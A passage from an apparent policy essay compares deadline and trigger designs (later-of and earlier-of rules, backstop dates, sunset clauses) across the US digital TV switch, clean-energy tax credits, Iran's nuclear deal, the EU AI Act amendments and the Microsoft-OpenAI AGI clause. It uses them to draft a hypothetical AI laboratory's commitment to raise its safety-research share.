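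The mortgage case supports Lipton better than the debit card case does. He stresses that banks could only gain from attacking the cap, but it was merchants who brought the 2011 lawsuit, because they wanted a lower cap. He describes the second lawsuit as essentially a repeat. He suggests that Congress could have set a default cap of about 10 cents. Banks would then have had good reason to leave the Fed's 21 cents alone, but merchants would have had more reason to sue, since winning would have cut the cap by half. A default discourages those it hurts from delaying or suing, but encourages those it favours to do both. Mortgage lenders were also in a weak position to resist because they had just helped cause a financial crisis, whereas debit card fees set two organised industries against each other.

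Lipton concedes that hammers are blunt and that Congress finds it harder to agree on a default than to delegate the question. The drawbacks Magill found also count against hammers, and they are the best argument for leaving enforcement to the courts. A judge can hear why an agency is late and allow more time for a difficult scientific question, which a fixed default cannot do. EPA's consent decree gave it a schedule it had agreed to, but the last of the resulting rules came 14 years after the law. Court enforcement also needs a plaintiff with a right to sue, and a laboratory's voluntary promise may give nobody that right.

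Congress can also reward an agency for finishing a rule, either by giving it extra money or by withholding money until it finishes, as a 1987 statute did with part of the budget of certain transport offices. A reward avoids imposing a crude default on anyone, but somebody has to pay for it, and it has to exceed what the recipient gains from delay. In the earlier gaming example, a year of delay was worth $100 million to the laboratory, so a smaller payment for starting a year early would not change its decision. Rewards can still complement a backstop date. Preference in government contracts, for example, could make it worthwhile to start sooner.

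### What the laboratory's default needs

The strongest of these defaults was the ban of May 1990. Anyone could tell what it prohibited, it took effect without another decision, and it hurt the companies that had gained from delay. The laboratory's promise would also hurt the party that gains from delay, because on the third anniversary the laboratory loses a fifth of its automated labour to safety work. But the promise is less clear about what it requires and less certain to take effect without another decision.

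Even with a figure of 30%, the parties could argue about what counts as safety research. A laboratory that could no longer dispute the trigger could still dispute the duty, for instance by relabelling capability work as safety research. The promise should therefore include a definition that applies unless the parties agree on a better one. Dean and Larsen's strict rule, under which any computing that advances capabilities counts as capability work, would do. It is simple, and the laboratory would want to negotiate something more flexible before year three.

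The promise also shouldn't depend on a document the laboratory has yet to write. Suppose the laboratory promised that in year three it would carry out its published plan for expanding safety research. If it published no plan, it would have no obligation, just as an FDA that proposed nothing would have faced no default. It would be safer to make the 30% binding from the third anniversary and let a plan replace it only once an outside auditor has accepted the plan.

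A hammer, or default that takes effect after a missed deadline, could also settle the meaning of "lead" before it causes trouble. The promise could give the laboratory and its critics six months to agree on a definition. If they failed, a broad definition would apply, under which AI systems lead any project where they do most of the work. The laboratory would have a strong reason to negotiate, but its critics could get their preferred definition by waiting, much as merchants could have gained from a 10-cent default. When both sides can stall, the default should be one that neither wants. That default could be a definition somewhat broader than the laboratory's and narrower than the critics', written into the promise at signing.

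How severe to make the default is a matter of judgement. If the share rose only from 10% to 12%, the laboratory could comfortably wait for the date. If it rose to 90%, investors and perhaps the government would press for a rescue as the date approached, and the laboratory might count on one. The waste law dealt with this by imposing milder defaults first. The laboratory could likewise raise its safety share to 20% after two years and 30% after three. The first step would do less harm if it came too early, and it would show whether the laboratory could find useful safety projects for twice the labour before the share tripled.

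## When a condition can postpone the date, and when the date relaxes the rule

A statutory hammer works because the date does not change when an agency misses it. Other laws set a date and list conditions that postpone it, and some agreements use a date to lift a restriction. Both kinds of clause can be worded almost identically to the laboratory's promise to raise its safety share by year three.

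### Television stations that waited for their viewers

American television began to move from analogue to digital broadcasting in the 1990s. Old sets needed a converter to show digital broadcasts, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, gave each station a second channel. According to the Congressional Research Service, stations could broadcast in both formats until viewers had new equipment, and would then return one channel. The government wanted the frequencies for the emergency services and for auction to wireless companies.

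The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 set 31 December 2006 as the last day for analogue licences. The next clause ordered the FCC to extend that date for any station that asked, if it found at least one of three conditions in the station's market:

- A station belonging to one of the four largest networks was not yet broadcasting digitally, despite due diligence.
- Converters for analogue sets were not generally available.
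- At least 15% of households with television lacked digital reception, because they neither subscribed to a cable or satellite service that carried the local digital stations nor owned a digital set or a converter.

This was a later-of rule, although the clause does not contain the word "later". In his testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *Digital Broadcast Television Transition*, Goldstein (2005) summarised the rule as December 2006 or the day when 85% of a market's households could receive digital signals, "whichever is later".

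Each condition on such a list can only delay the change. If each of the three obstacles independently had an 80% chance of disappearing by the end of 2006, the chance of switching on time would be 51%.

### Who counts as a digital household

The third condition sounds like a matter for a simple survey, and the members of Congress who settled the final text wanted one that consumers could answer with "yes" or "no". But in early 2003, less than four years before the date, the FCC was still asking the public how to read most of its terms. The choice of reading could decide when a market switched:

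| Open question | Reading that favours an earlier switch | Reading that favours a later switch |
|---|---|---|
| Which digital stations must a cable system carry before its subscribers count? | Those with a legal right to carriage | Every one in the market |
| Must subscribers have equipment that can show digital signals? | No | Yes |
| Does it count if the cable company converts the signal to analogue first? | Yes | No |
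| What is a station's market? | The area its own signal reaches | The wider area that the ratings company Nielsen assigns to it |

On the strictest reading, if a cable system failed to carry just one digital station, its subscribers would count only if they had digital equipment of their own. Almost every market had a digital station that cable did not carry. The FCC also noticed that a station could game the rule by refusing to let a cable company carry its signal. The company's subscribers would then not count, which would help every station in the market keep its analogue licence.

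It was also unclear whether a station had to show that it qualified for an extension. The clause could be read that way, but according to the report that accompanied the law, the FCC was expected to carry out its own surveys.

Cable mattered because more than two-thirds of Americans received their television that way, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2002). Cable companies had little reason to help, because their capacity was scarce and a station's digital channel often showed the same programmes as its analogue one.

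Estimates of how many households relied on an antenna alone also differed. Goldstein's figure, from a survey of 2,471 households, was 19%, plus or minus two points. He noted that the FCC's figures implied about 15%. Kruger and Moore (2006) report in *The Digital TV Transition* that the Consumer Electronics Association put it below 13%. If every cable and satellite household counted as digital and no antenna household did, the country as a whole would fail the test on the first estimate, be borderline on the second and pass on the third.

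In 2004 Kenneth Ferree, head of the FCC's Media Bureau, proposed to settle the matter by changing which households counted as digital. His plan appears in the record of a hearing that June, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Completing the Digital Television Transition* (2016). Stations had a legal right to make cable companies carry their analogue signals. Under his plan, that right would apply to their digital signals instead by 1 January 2009, and cable companies could convert those signals for customers with old sets. All cable households, almost 70% of the total, would then count as digital. Ferree expected nearly every market to reach 85% that day, although many households would count without having bought anything.

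The plan was reasonable if the test was meant to keep people from losing television, since cable customers would have kept watching as before. Broadcasters objected that it would discourage people from buying digital sets and cut off antenna households that could not afford new equipment. The dispute was now about what counted as a digital household, so an official who could set that definition could largely determine the date.

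### A date that depended on its own effect

According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), few if any observers believed the country would reach 85% by 2006. Ferree himself expected most stations to qualify for extensions. Because the switch would not happen until most households had replaced their sets, each household had little reason to replace a working one. More than 95% of the sets sold in 2001 were analogue only, and Americans bought another 24.7 million such sets in 2003.

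The uncertainty held up other preparations. Several of the 45 companies, trade groups and other interested parties that GAO interviewed said an effective public information campaign required certainty about the date, according to its *Digital Television Transition* (2005). One manufacturer wanted the campaign to begin six to twelve months before analogue service ended, which nobody could schedule without knowing the end date. Jane Harman, a member of Congress who wanted the frequencies for police and fire services, told the Senate committee that those services could not start investing in new radios without a "tangible date".

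The rule was therefore circular, because the date would hold only if households were ready, and households and companies would prepare only if they believed in the date. A firm date in 1997 would have given people a reason to prepare, but it would not have solved everything, because low prices for analogue sets and a shortage of digital programmes also slowed the change.

The FCC's treatment of an earlier deadline gave stations another reason to expect leniency. Commercial stations were supposed to begin digital broadcasts by May 2002, and about three-quarters missed that date. The FCC gave more time to 772 of the 843 stations that asked for it, and 141 stations later asked for a third extension.

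Harman called the 2006 exceptions a "loophole" and blamed the broadcasters, who had paid nothing for their original licences and could keep two channels for as long as the test failed. She was campaigning for her own bill to abolish the exceptions. Others in Congress had good reasons to keep them. About 45 million analogue sets were in homes without cable or satellite, according to Rick Boucher, another member, and a quarter of households with incomes below $30,000 depended on an antenna. These households were more at risk from an early switch than a late one, so a later-of rule suited them. But the delay hurt the emergency services, and the rule set no limit on how long they might wait.

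The laboratory could run into the same circularity. Its promise might excuse it in year three if it did not yet have enough good safety projects for the extra labour. This exception could prevent useless research, but the laboratory would then gain from leaving the projects unplanned, and the date would no longer give it a reason to hire the people who could plan them.

### A fixed date, moved once

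By February 2005, Congress was considering a date without exceptions. At the hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Role of Technology in Achieving a Hard Deadline* (2005), Edward Markey predicted that the budget would force Congress to set one, because the government could not collect auction proceeds until it had frequencies to sell. The House then proposed 31 December 2008 and the Senate proposed 7 April 2009. They settled on 17 February 2009, and President Bush signed the law on 8 February 2006.

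The law also helped unprepared households pay for converters, whereas the 1997 law had delayed the switch until households were ready. It ordered the FCC to auction the frequencies in early 2008 and set aside up to $1.5 billion of the proceeds for the converters. Each household could request two $40 coupons.

The share of households with no television ready for the switch to digital broadcasting fell from 9.8% in May 2008 to 6.8% in December, according to Nielsen figures that the Congressional Research Service (2009) reproduces. The fixed date and the coupons probably helped, but so did cheaper digital sets and an FCC rule requiring a digital tuner in all new sets.

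On 5 January 2009, six weeks before the switch, the coupon programme reached its spending limit and began putting people on a waiting list. President-elect Obama's transition team asked Congress to consider postponing the switch. Supporters argued that a few more months would leave time to fund the coupons and staff the telephone help lines. Opponents replied that a new date would confuse viewers who had heard the old one for years, and that stations would have to pay to run two transmitters for longer. The outgoing commerce secretary suggested keeping the date and authorising the coupon programme to spend another $250 million.

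Congress postponed the end of analogue broadcasts. By then, 5.8 million households had taken no steps to prepare and more than three million people were waiting for coupons, according to TV Technology's *Obama signs DTV delay*. The central provision of the *DTV Delay Act* (2009) replaced one date with another. Obama signed the act on 11 February, six days before the old date, and full-power stations ended their analogue broadcasts on 12 June 2009.

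The switch came almost two and a half years after the date in the 1997 law, but less than four months after the fixed date that replaced it. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the fixed date, because Congress chose it when digital sets were already spreading. Removing the condition from the law also did not remove the worry behind it. Congress still thought too many households were wholly unprepared, although the national share was less than half the old 15% threshold. But this time Congress had to pass a new law to delay the switch, and that law gave viewers and companies an exact new date.

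### A tax credit with no certain end

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 used a later-of rule to phase out its clean electricity tax credits for companies that invest in power plants with no net greenhouse gas emissions or produce electricity from them. The phase-out counted from the "applicable year", which was "the later of" 2032 and the year in which the Treasury secretary determined that emissions from American electricity production had fallen to 25% or less of their 2022 level.

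Plants whose construction began in the first year after the applicable year would still earn the full credit. Those begun in the second year would earn 75% of it, those begun in the third would earn 50%, and later plants would earn nothing. The earliest possible reduction therefore applied to plants begun in 2034.

Rapid progress could not have brought the phase-out forward. If emissions had fallen by 75% by 2029, the count would still have started from 2032. Slow progress would have prolonged the credits, possibly for decades. Emissions would have to fall by almost 13% a year to reach the target by 2032, and at 5% a year they would reach it in 2050.

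In the climate law, the later-of rule did what its supporters wanted. The rule in the television law had delayed a change that Congress was trying to bring about, but here it delayed the end of support for such a change, guaranteeing that support would last until the change was largely complete. Investors in plants that take many years to plan and build had good reason to value that guarantee. The disadvantage was that the Treasury could not predict when the cost would end.

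In July 2025, long before either part of the rule could take effect, a tax law called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act removed the emissions condition. For technologies such as nuclear and geothermal power, the phase-out now counts from 2032 regardless of emissions. But wind and solar plants that begin construction after 4 July 2026 must be in service by the end of 2027 to earn the credits.

Under the old law, support for nuclear and geothermal plants would last until at least 2032 and could be extended. The new law removed only the possibility of an extension, making 2032 the fixed end. If emissions fell 5% a year, this change would shorten the period of full credits by 18 years.

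### Iran's Transition Day

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for staged relief from sanctions. One stage, called Transition Day, would begin eight years after the agreement's formal adoption or when the International Atomic Energy Agency reported its "Broader Conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, "whichever is earlier".

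This has the same structure as the laboratory's promise, which is triggered by a finding or a date, whichever comes first. But here the trigger relaxes restrictions. On Transition Day, the European Union was to end more of its sanctions, and the American government was to ask Congress to repeal others. United Nations restrictions on Iran's missile activities ended on the same terms, under Security Council Resolution 2231. A favourable finding could bring that relief forward, but without one it would still come on the fixed date.

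The agency had not drawn a Broader Conclusion by the fixed date, 18 October 2023. The United States had left the agreement in 2018, and Iran had begun to exceed its nuclear limits in 2019. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which the agency requires for a Broader Conclusion.

The United Nations missile restrictions lapsed that day as scheduled. Russia or China could have vetoed a new Security Council resolution to keep them. France, Germany and Britain could have brought them back through snapback, a procedure in Resolution 2231 that no veto could block, but they did not use it in 2023. Instead, the three countries announced in September that they would keep their own sanctions because Iran had broken the agreement, and the European Union adopted the necessary measures the day before the UN restrictions lapsed. The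 date therefore ended only the restrictions that expired automatically, not those that governments had to lift themselves.

A second date forced a decision in 2025. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, and the snapback procedure would expire with it. Under snapback, a party to the agreement could complain that another was in serious breach, and the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This was a kind of hammer provision, since the sanctions would return if the Council deadlocked.

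Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 August, France, Germany and Britain began the snapback procedure. The Council adopted neither a resolution to continue the sanctions relief nor a later proposal from Russia and China for a six-month delay. The sanctions and the missile restrictions that had lapsed in 2023 returned at the end of September, about three weeks before the snapback procedure would have expired. Iran, Russia and China deny that the snapback was lawful.

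The agreement collapsed mainly because of the American withdrawal and Iran's breaches, not because of the wording of Transition Day. Iran might also have refused to sign a stricter clause. With "later" in place of "earlier", it would have had to wait, perhaps for decades, for a finding by an agency it did not control. The eight-year limit was one of the concessions that secured Iran's consent. But it meant that, unless a party used snapback, the restrictions would end on schedule even if inspectors had learned nothing reassuring by then.

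### A test for the direction of a clause

These cases differ in whether the date tightens or relaxes the duty, and in whether the condition can bring the change forward or only postpone it.

| | The condition can bring the change forward | The condition can only push the change back |
|---|---|---|
| The date tightens the duty | Laboratory's promise: 30% for safety by year three at the latest | Television, 1997: analogue broadcasts end in 2006 at the earliest |
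| The date relaxes the duty | Iran, 2015: missile restrictions end after eight years at the latest | Clean electricity, 2022: the phase-out counts from 2032 at the earliest |

An earlier-of rule protects people for longer than a later-of rule when it starts a safeguard, and for less time when it ends one. Parties who want the longest protection should therefore start a safeguard at the earlier of two events and end it at the later.

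The laboratory's promise could contain both. Suppose the 30% share may lapse in year ten, or when an outside auditor finds that the extra safety research is no longer needed:

| Auditor's finding | Share lapses at the earlier | Share lapses at the later |
|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
| Year 14 | Year 10 | Year 14 |
| Never | Year 10 | Never |

If the share lapses in year ten or on the auditor's finding, whichever comes first, the laboratory can wait for year ten without showing that anything is safe, as Iran could wait for its eighth year. If the share lapses only once both have happened, the laboratory has a reason to help the auditor reach a finding, but it may be bound forever if no auditor is willing to give one, and it might reasonably refuse those terms. The parties could compromise by letting the share fall to 20% in year ten and requiring the finding only to end the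 remaining 20%.

Drafters should apply the test to what a clause does, because it may not contain the words "earlier" or "later". In "The share rises to 30% in year three, unless AI systems still lead fewer than half of the research projects", the exception creates a later-of rule and removes the protection that the backstop date was supposed to give. A power to grant extensions has the same effect if its conditions are easy to meet.

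The "unless" in a rolling date does less harm, because a missing or inconclusive test starts the duty. Drafters need to check what happens when nobody makes a finding. Without one, full support would have continued under the 2022 credits, while the restrictions on Iran ended. The television law allowed an extension only if the FCC found that a condition held, so on paper a stalled survey would not have delayed the switch. This default helped little, because everyone expected the survey to show that households were not ready.

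The same date can also tighten one duty and relax another. On Transition Day, Iran was supposed to get relief from sanctions, but it was also supposed to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which would have made wider inspections a lasting obligation. A laboratory might similarly agree to a higher safety share in year three if its duty to admit outside testers ended the same day. The two questions would have to be answered separately for each duty, and the duty to admit testers would fail the test, because the testers would leave just when someone needed to check the new share.

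## Two AI arrangements that moved from a trigger to fixed dates

American television switched to digital on a fixed date only after Congress dropped a condition for the switch. In 2026, negotiators also dropped conditions from two AI arrangements. The European Union had considered starting certain duties when companies had enough support to comply or on a set date, whichever came first, but kept only the date. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that certain payments would end when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, but replaced that condition with a fixed year.

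Both arrangements show that parties can replace a trigger with fixed dates when they renegotiate. Neither is a direct precedent for the laboratory's promise, though, because neither used a measured capability to start a safety duty.

### The proposed trigger in Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Many of them concern "high-risk" AI systems, which are either stand-alone systems for sensitive work such as hiring, education, policing and border control, or systems embedded in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. Providers of both kinds must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Under the original law, these duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for embedded ones.

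By late 2025 the preparations were behind schedule. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, and some governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. In November, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) offered a way to wait for this support without waiting indefinitely. The proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have rewritten Article 113 of the Act, which sets the starting dates, to work as follows:

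1. The Commission decides whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available. These may include standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines.
2. If they are, it adopts a formal decision to that effect.
3. The duties apply six months after the decision for stand-alone systems and 12 months after it for embedded ones.
4. Without a decision, or if the decision comes too late to bring the start forward, the duties apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

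This is an earlier-of rule with a notice period. If *T* is the day of the Commission's decision, the duties for stand-alone systems start at min(*T* + 6 months, 2 December 2027). With invented decision dates, the rule gives these results:

| Commission's decision | Start for stand-alone systems | Start for embedded systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
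| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A decision would have made no difference for stand-alone systems if it came after 2 June 2027, or for any system if it came after 2 August 2027.

The trigger measured how ready companies were to comply, not what AI systems could do. A sudden large increase in capability would not have started the duties sooner, and further delays to the standards would have postponed them until the backstop dates, however much harm the systems were doing. A capability trigger is meant to start duties when people need the protection. In its proposal, the Commission assumed that need already existed and based the timing on whether companies could provide the protection at a reasonable cost.

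The Commission would also have been judging some of its own work, because its guidelines were among the measures that had to be adequate. Denmark pointed out to the other governments that the Commission had already missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

### Why lawmakers kept only the dates

To change the law, the Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. In February 2026, 21 of the 27 governments commented on a draft that already contained only the fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their replies, some preliminary. Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland and Sweden supported fixed dates. Ireland considered them essential for legal certainty, and Estonia wanted deadlines that were "clear and fixed,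 rather than flexible".

Germany gave the fullest reasons. It agreed that companies needed standards before the duties began, but thought the Commission's mechanism risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted the governments to have a larger part in judging whether the support was adequate, because their authorities would supervise most of the systems. It also wanted the law to specify the criteria for that judgment. Any capability trigger raises the same questions about who decides and by what standard.

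The Council adopted its position, with fixed dates, on 13 March. Five days later, two parliamentary committees backed the same dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason. The full Parliament then adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and cited the same reason, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both parliamentary votes covered a whole package, including a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so the margins don't measure support for fixed dates alone.

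The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which chaired the talks, said in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* that the law provided "greater legal certainty". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to begin. Article 113 unconditionally sets 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which the Commission had proposed as the latest possible dates.

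The final law repeats the Commission's reasons for a delay almost word for word, but it no longer makes the duties conditional on support for companies. Its preamble instead asks the Commission to have the necessary measures in place "in due time". If the Commission fails to do so, the duties still begin, and companies will have to meet them without the promised support.

### What the early start was worth

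Without the trigger, the duties can't begin before December 2027, even if every standard is finished sooner. If the final law had kept the trigger and the Commission had adopted its decision on the day the law took effect, the duties would have begun in late January 2027 for stand-alone systems and in late July 2027 for embedded ones. The public therefore lost at most about ten months of protection for stand-alone systems and a year for embedded ones. The loss is probably smaller, because the standards were late and the Commission had no obvious reason to hurry its decision.

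Some systems, though, will remain exempt after the delay ends. High-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, as are new units of the same model, so each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a set date, 2 August 2030. Spain objected that the exemption left these systems without effective oversight and proposed that all of them comply by 2030, but the final law did not adopt the proposal.

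The final law gave companies 16 months' notice for a stand-alone system, whereas the proposal guaranteed only six. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports a Commission estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical, so lawmakers had no estimate from such an assessment of what people would lose from the delay.

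Many critics objected to the delay itself, with or without a trigger. Niestadt records that the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about it, and that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech warned that the changes would leave people with even less protection against harmful AI systems. The critics have a good case on timing, since high-risk systems are already in use. In the terms used earlier for the laboratory, the need *C* has already arrived, so every month before the duties begin is a month late. Defenders of the delay can reply that duties without standards might produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timeline reasonable.

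Austria suggested a third option, in which the duties would begin on the original date but authorities could not impose penalties until later. In the meantime, authorities could advise companies and ask them to correct faults. This would have protected people sooner without punishing companies for the lack of standards, but companies could have ignored the advice without penalty during that period.

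Business groups disagreed about the trigger. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that became law. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted to link the dates to the availability of standards and guidance, and two telecommunications associations wanted the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place. The groups that favoured a link wanted a guarantee that the duties would not begin before the standards existed. That would have required either a trigger with no fixed date or a rule that the duties begin on the later of the two. The Commission's trigger could only bring the duties forward from the latest date. Small firms therefore lost little when the lawmakers removed it, because it would never have given them more time than the fixed dates do.

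### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The clause had no fixed end date.

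The charter's definition is much too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars, because reasonable people could disagree for years about what counts as "most" work and how well a system must do it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement from 2023 used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison quotes another outlet's summary of the report, so the figure is several steps removed from the contract.

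A profit figure is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A system might outperform people at most work long before anyone earned $100 billion from it, and a less capable product might earn that much if enough people bought it. The reported test also depended on the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

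The two companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI that it made. The companies did not tie everything to the panel's verdict in the same way. The table compares those terms with the ones that OpenAI (2026) announced the following April:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not stated |
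| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive |

Only Microsoft's research rights would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. These rights covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, as well as models meant only for research or internal use. Like the date in Iran's nuclear agreement, the 2030 date would end an obligation, in this case OpenAI's duty to share its methods.

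OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict, because it could then have kept its methods to itself and stopped accruing payments to Microsoft. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration. The same design would fail for the laboratory's promise, because the laboratory gains from a late verdict. The announcement mentions no way for the panel to act before OpenAI declared AGI, so under that design the laboratory could avoid a verdict by declaring nothing.

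The revenue payments were set to end when the panel verified AGI, with no fixed end date. If the panel had done so in 2027, OpenAI would have owed nothing on later revenue, although the companies had agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. Without verification, the obligation would have continued indefinitely. In February 2026, the companies jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later, they agreed that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

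Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and he cites The Verge for the same conclusion. He may be right, but the phrase applies only to the revenue payments. The April announcement does not state what happened to the research-rights clause or whether the panel still has a task. If the companies left that clause unchanged, one of the few known rules triggered by an AI capability or a fixed date, whichever comes first, is still in force.

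### Does predictability explain the change?

The negotiators gave much the same reason in both cases. European lawmakers wanted predictability and legal certainty, and OpenAI wrote that the "greater predictability" of the new agreement would help both companies build and operate AI at scale. This suggests that a fixed date helps all the negotiating parties plan, while an early trigger mainly helps people outside the negotiation. The parties can therefore all gain by giving up the trigger when they renegotiate, and none of them loses enough to defend it.

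The European case fits this fairly well. Companies learned when their duties would begin, and governments learned how long they had to prepare their authorities. Job applicants, patients and others affected by high-risk systems would have gained from an early start. Germany's position is the best evidence that the wish for certainty was not merely a cover for more delay. It asked for a fixed 12-month extension for both kinds of system. For stand-alone systems that meant August 2027, four months before the Commission's latest date.

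But people outside the talks had some influence. The same package gave providers of existing AI systems extra time to mark the images, sound, video and text those systems generate. Austria, Belgium, Greece, Poland and Spain opposed that extension, several of them because unmarked fakes could deceive the public. The Commission had proposed February 2027, and the final law set 2 December 2026. Governments were therefore willing to oppose a delay on the public's behalf, but apparently none that commented thought the chance of an early start for the high-risk duties was worth the same effort.

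The explanation fits Microsoft and OpenAI less well, because OpenAI stood to gain most from an early trigger and helped negotiate the change. Verified AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, and OpenAI gave up that chance as part of a wider exchange. It gained a cap on what it owes and the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, while Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The public also had less at stake in the trigger by then. In 2019 the clause could be read as a promise to keep AGI out of a commercial licence, but from October 2025 Microsoft's licence included models built after AGI.

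The vagueness of the triggers may explain the change better than a general wish for predictability. Judges, experts and lawyers could disagree about whether support was "adequate" or whether a system was AGI. The new OpenAI terms support this reading because they still combine a date with a measured condition: payments stop at the end of 2030 or when the total reaches a cap, whichever comes first. Accountants can check the cap, whereas the AGI condition that the companies dropped needed a panel of experts. If vagueness was the problem, a capability trigger could survive once the parties could measure it as easily as money, which present tests don't allow.

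Another possible explanation for the European outcome is lack of time. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* pointed out that if lawmakers had not finished by 2 August 2026, the original dates would have applied before the standards were ready. That prospect worked like a statutory hammer. Designing a better trigger, with criteria and a role for national governments, would have taken weeks that the negotiators did not have, whereas they could agree on two dates immediately. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the final deal's delay beyond April to disagreements about products that already have their own safety rules, rather than to the dates.

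The lawmakers may also have expected the trigger to achieve nothing. If standards were likely to arrive just before the latest dates, the Commission's mechanism would have added uncertainty without bringing the duties forward. In that case, even someone who cared only about protecting the public would have had good reason to drop it.

Two cases can't settle which of these explanations is right, especially since both were chosen because a trigger was dropped. Many company safety policies still contain capability triggers, and a fair comparison would have to include them. The stated reasons also come from the negotiators, who are unlikely to say they dropped a condition because it favoured someone else. At most, the cases suggest that a trigger is easy to bargain away when its wording is vague and the people it protects have no part in the talks.

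### Giving notice without dropping the trigger

If the laboratory asked to drop its trigger too, a notice period would give it some of the same predictability with less loss to the public. Suppose the share had to rise six months after the trigger fired or on the third anniversary, whichever came first. If the trigger fired after 18 months, the share would rise after two years, a year sooner than under the date alone. If the trigger fired less than six months before the anniversary, the laboratory would get less notice, because the share would still have to rise by the anniversary.

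European governments worried that six months of notice was too short for thousands of companies to redesign and document their products. The laboratory can reallocate automated labour within weeks and prepare safety projects before the trigger fires, so three months might be enough. The promise could also borrow from Austria's suggestion by starting the duty as soon as the trigger fires and delaying only the penalties until the notice period ends.

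## Who can move the date

The laboratory must raise its safety share in year three only if that date is still in the promise. A backstop date takes effect by default, so anyone who wants a delay has to get the text changed. With a sunset clause, the rule lapses unless its supporters get it renewed.

Renewing a rule and postponing a backstop date, though, both require somebody to act to keep things as they are. American legislatures have faced expiring laws for decades, and their record suggests how much the need to act protects a date.

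### Surveillance powers that outlived their dates

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress widened the government's surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. Section 215 let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations, such as business records. Another provision allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. In 2004 Congress added a "lone wolf" power to watch foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a foreign group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) suggests that Congress made these three powers temporary because of concerns about civil liberties. They were due to end on 31 December 2005.

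The surveillance powers lasted until 15 March 2020. Liu lists eight laws that extended them, four of them for about three months or less. One came a day late, after the powers had lapsed in June 2015. At least two of the eight added limits. The reauthorisation act of 2005 required a senior FBI official to approve requests for library records, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 restricted surveillance after the press had revealed the bulk collection of telephone records. The expiry dates therefore gave critics some bargaining power, even though Congress kept moving them.

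In March 2020 the House passed another three-year extension with modest reforms, but the two chambers never agreed on a text, according to the digital rights group EFF. After the powers lapsed, they still applied to investigations that had begun, and offences that had taken place, before the expiry date.

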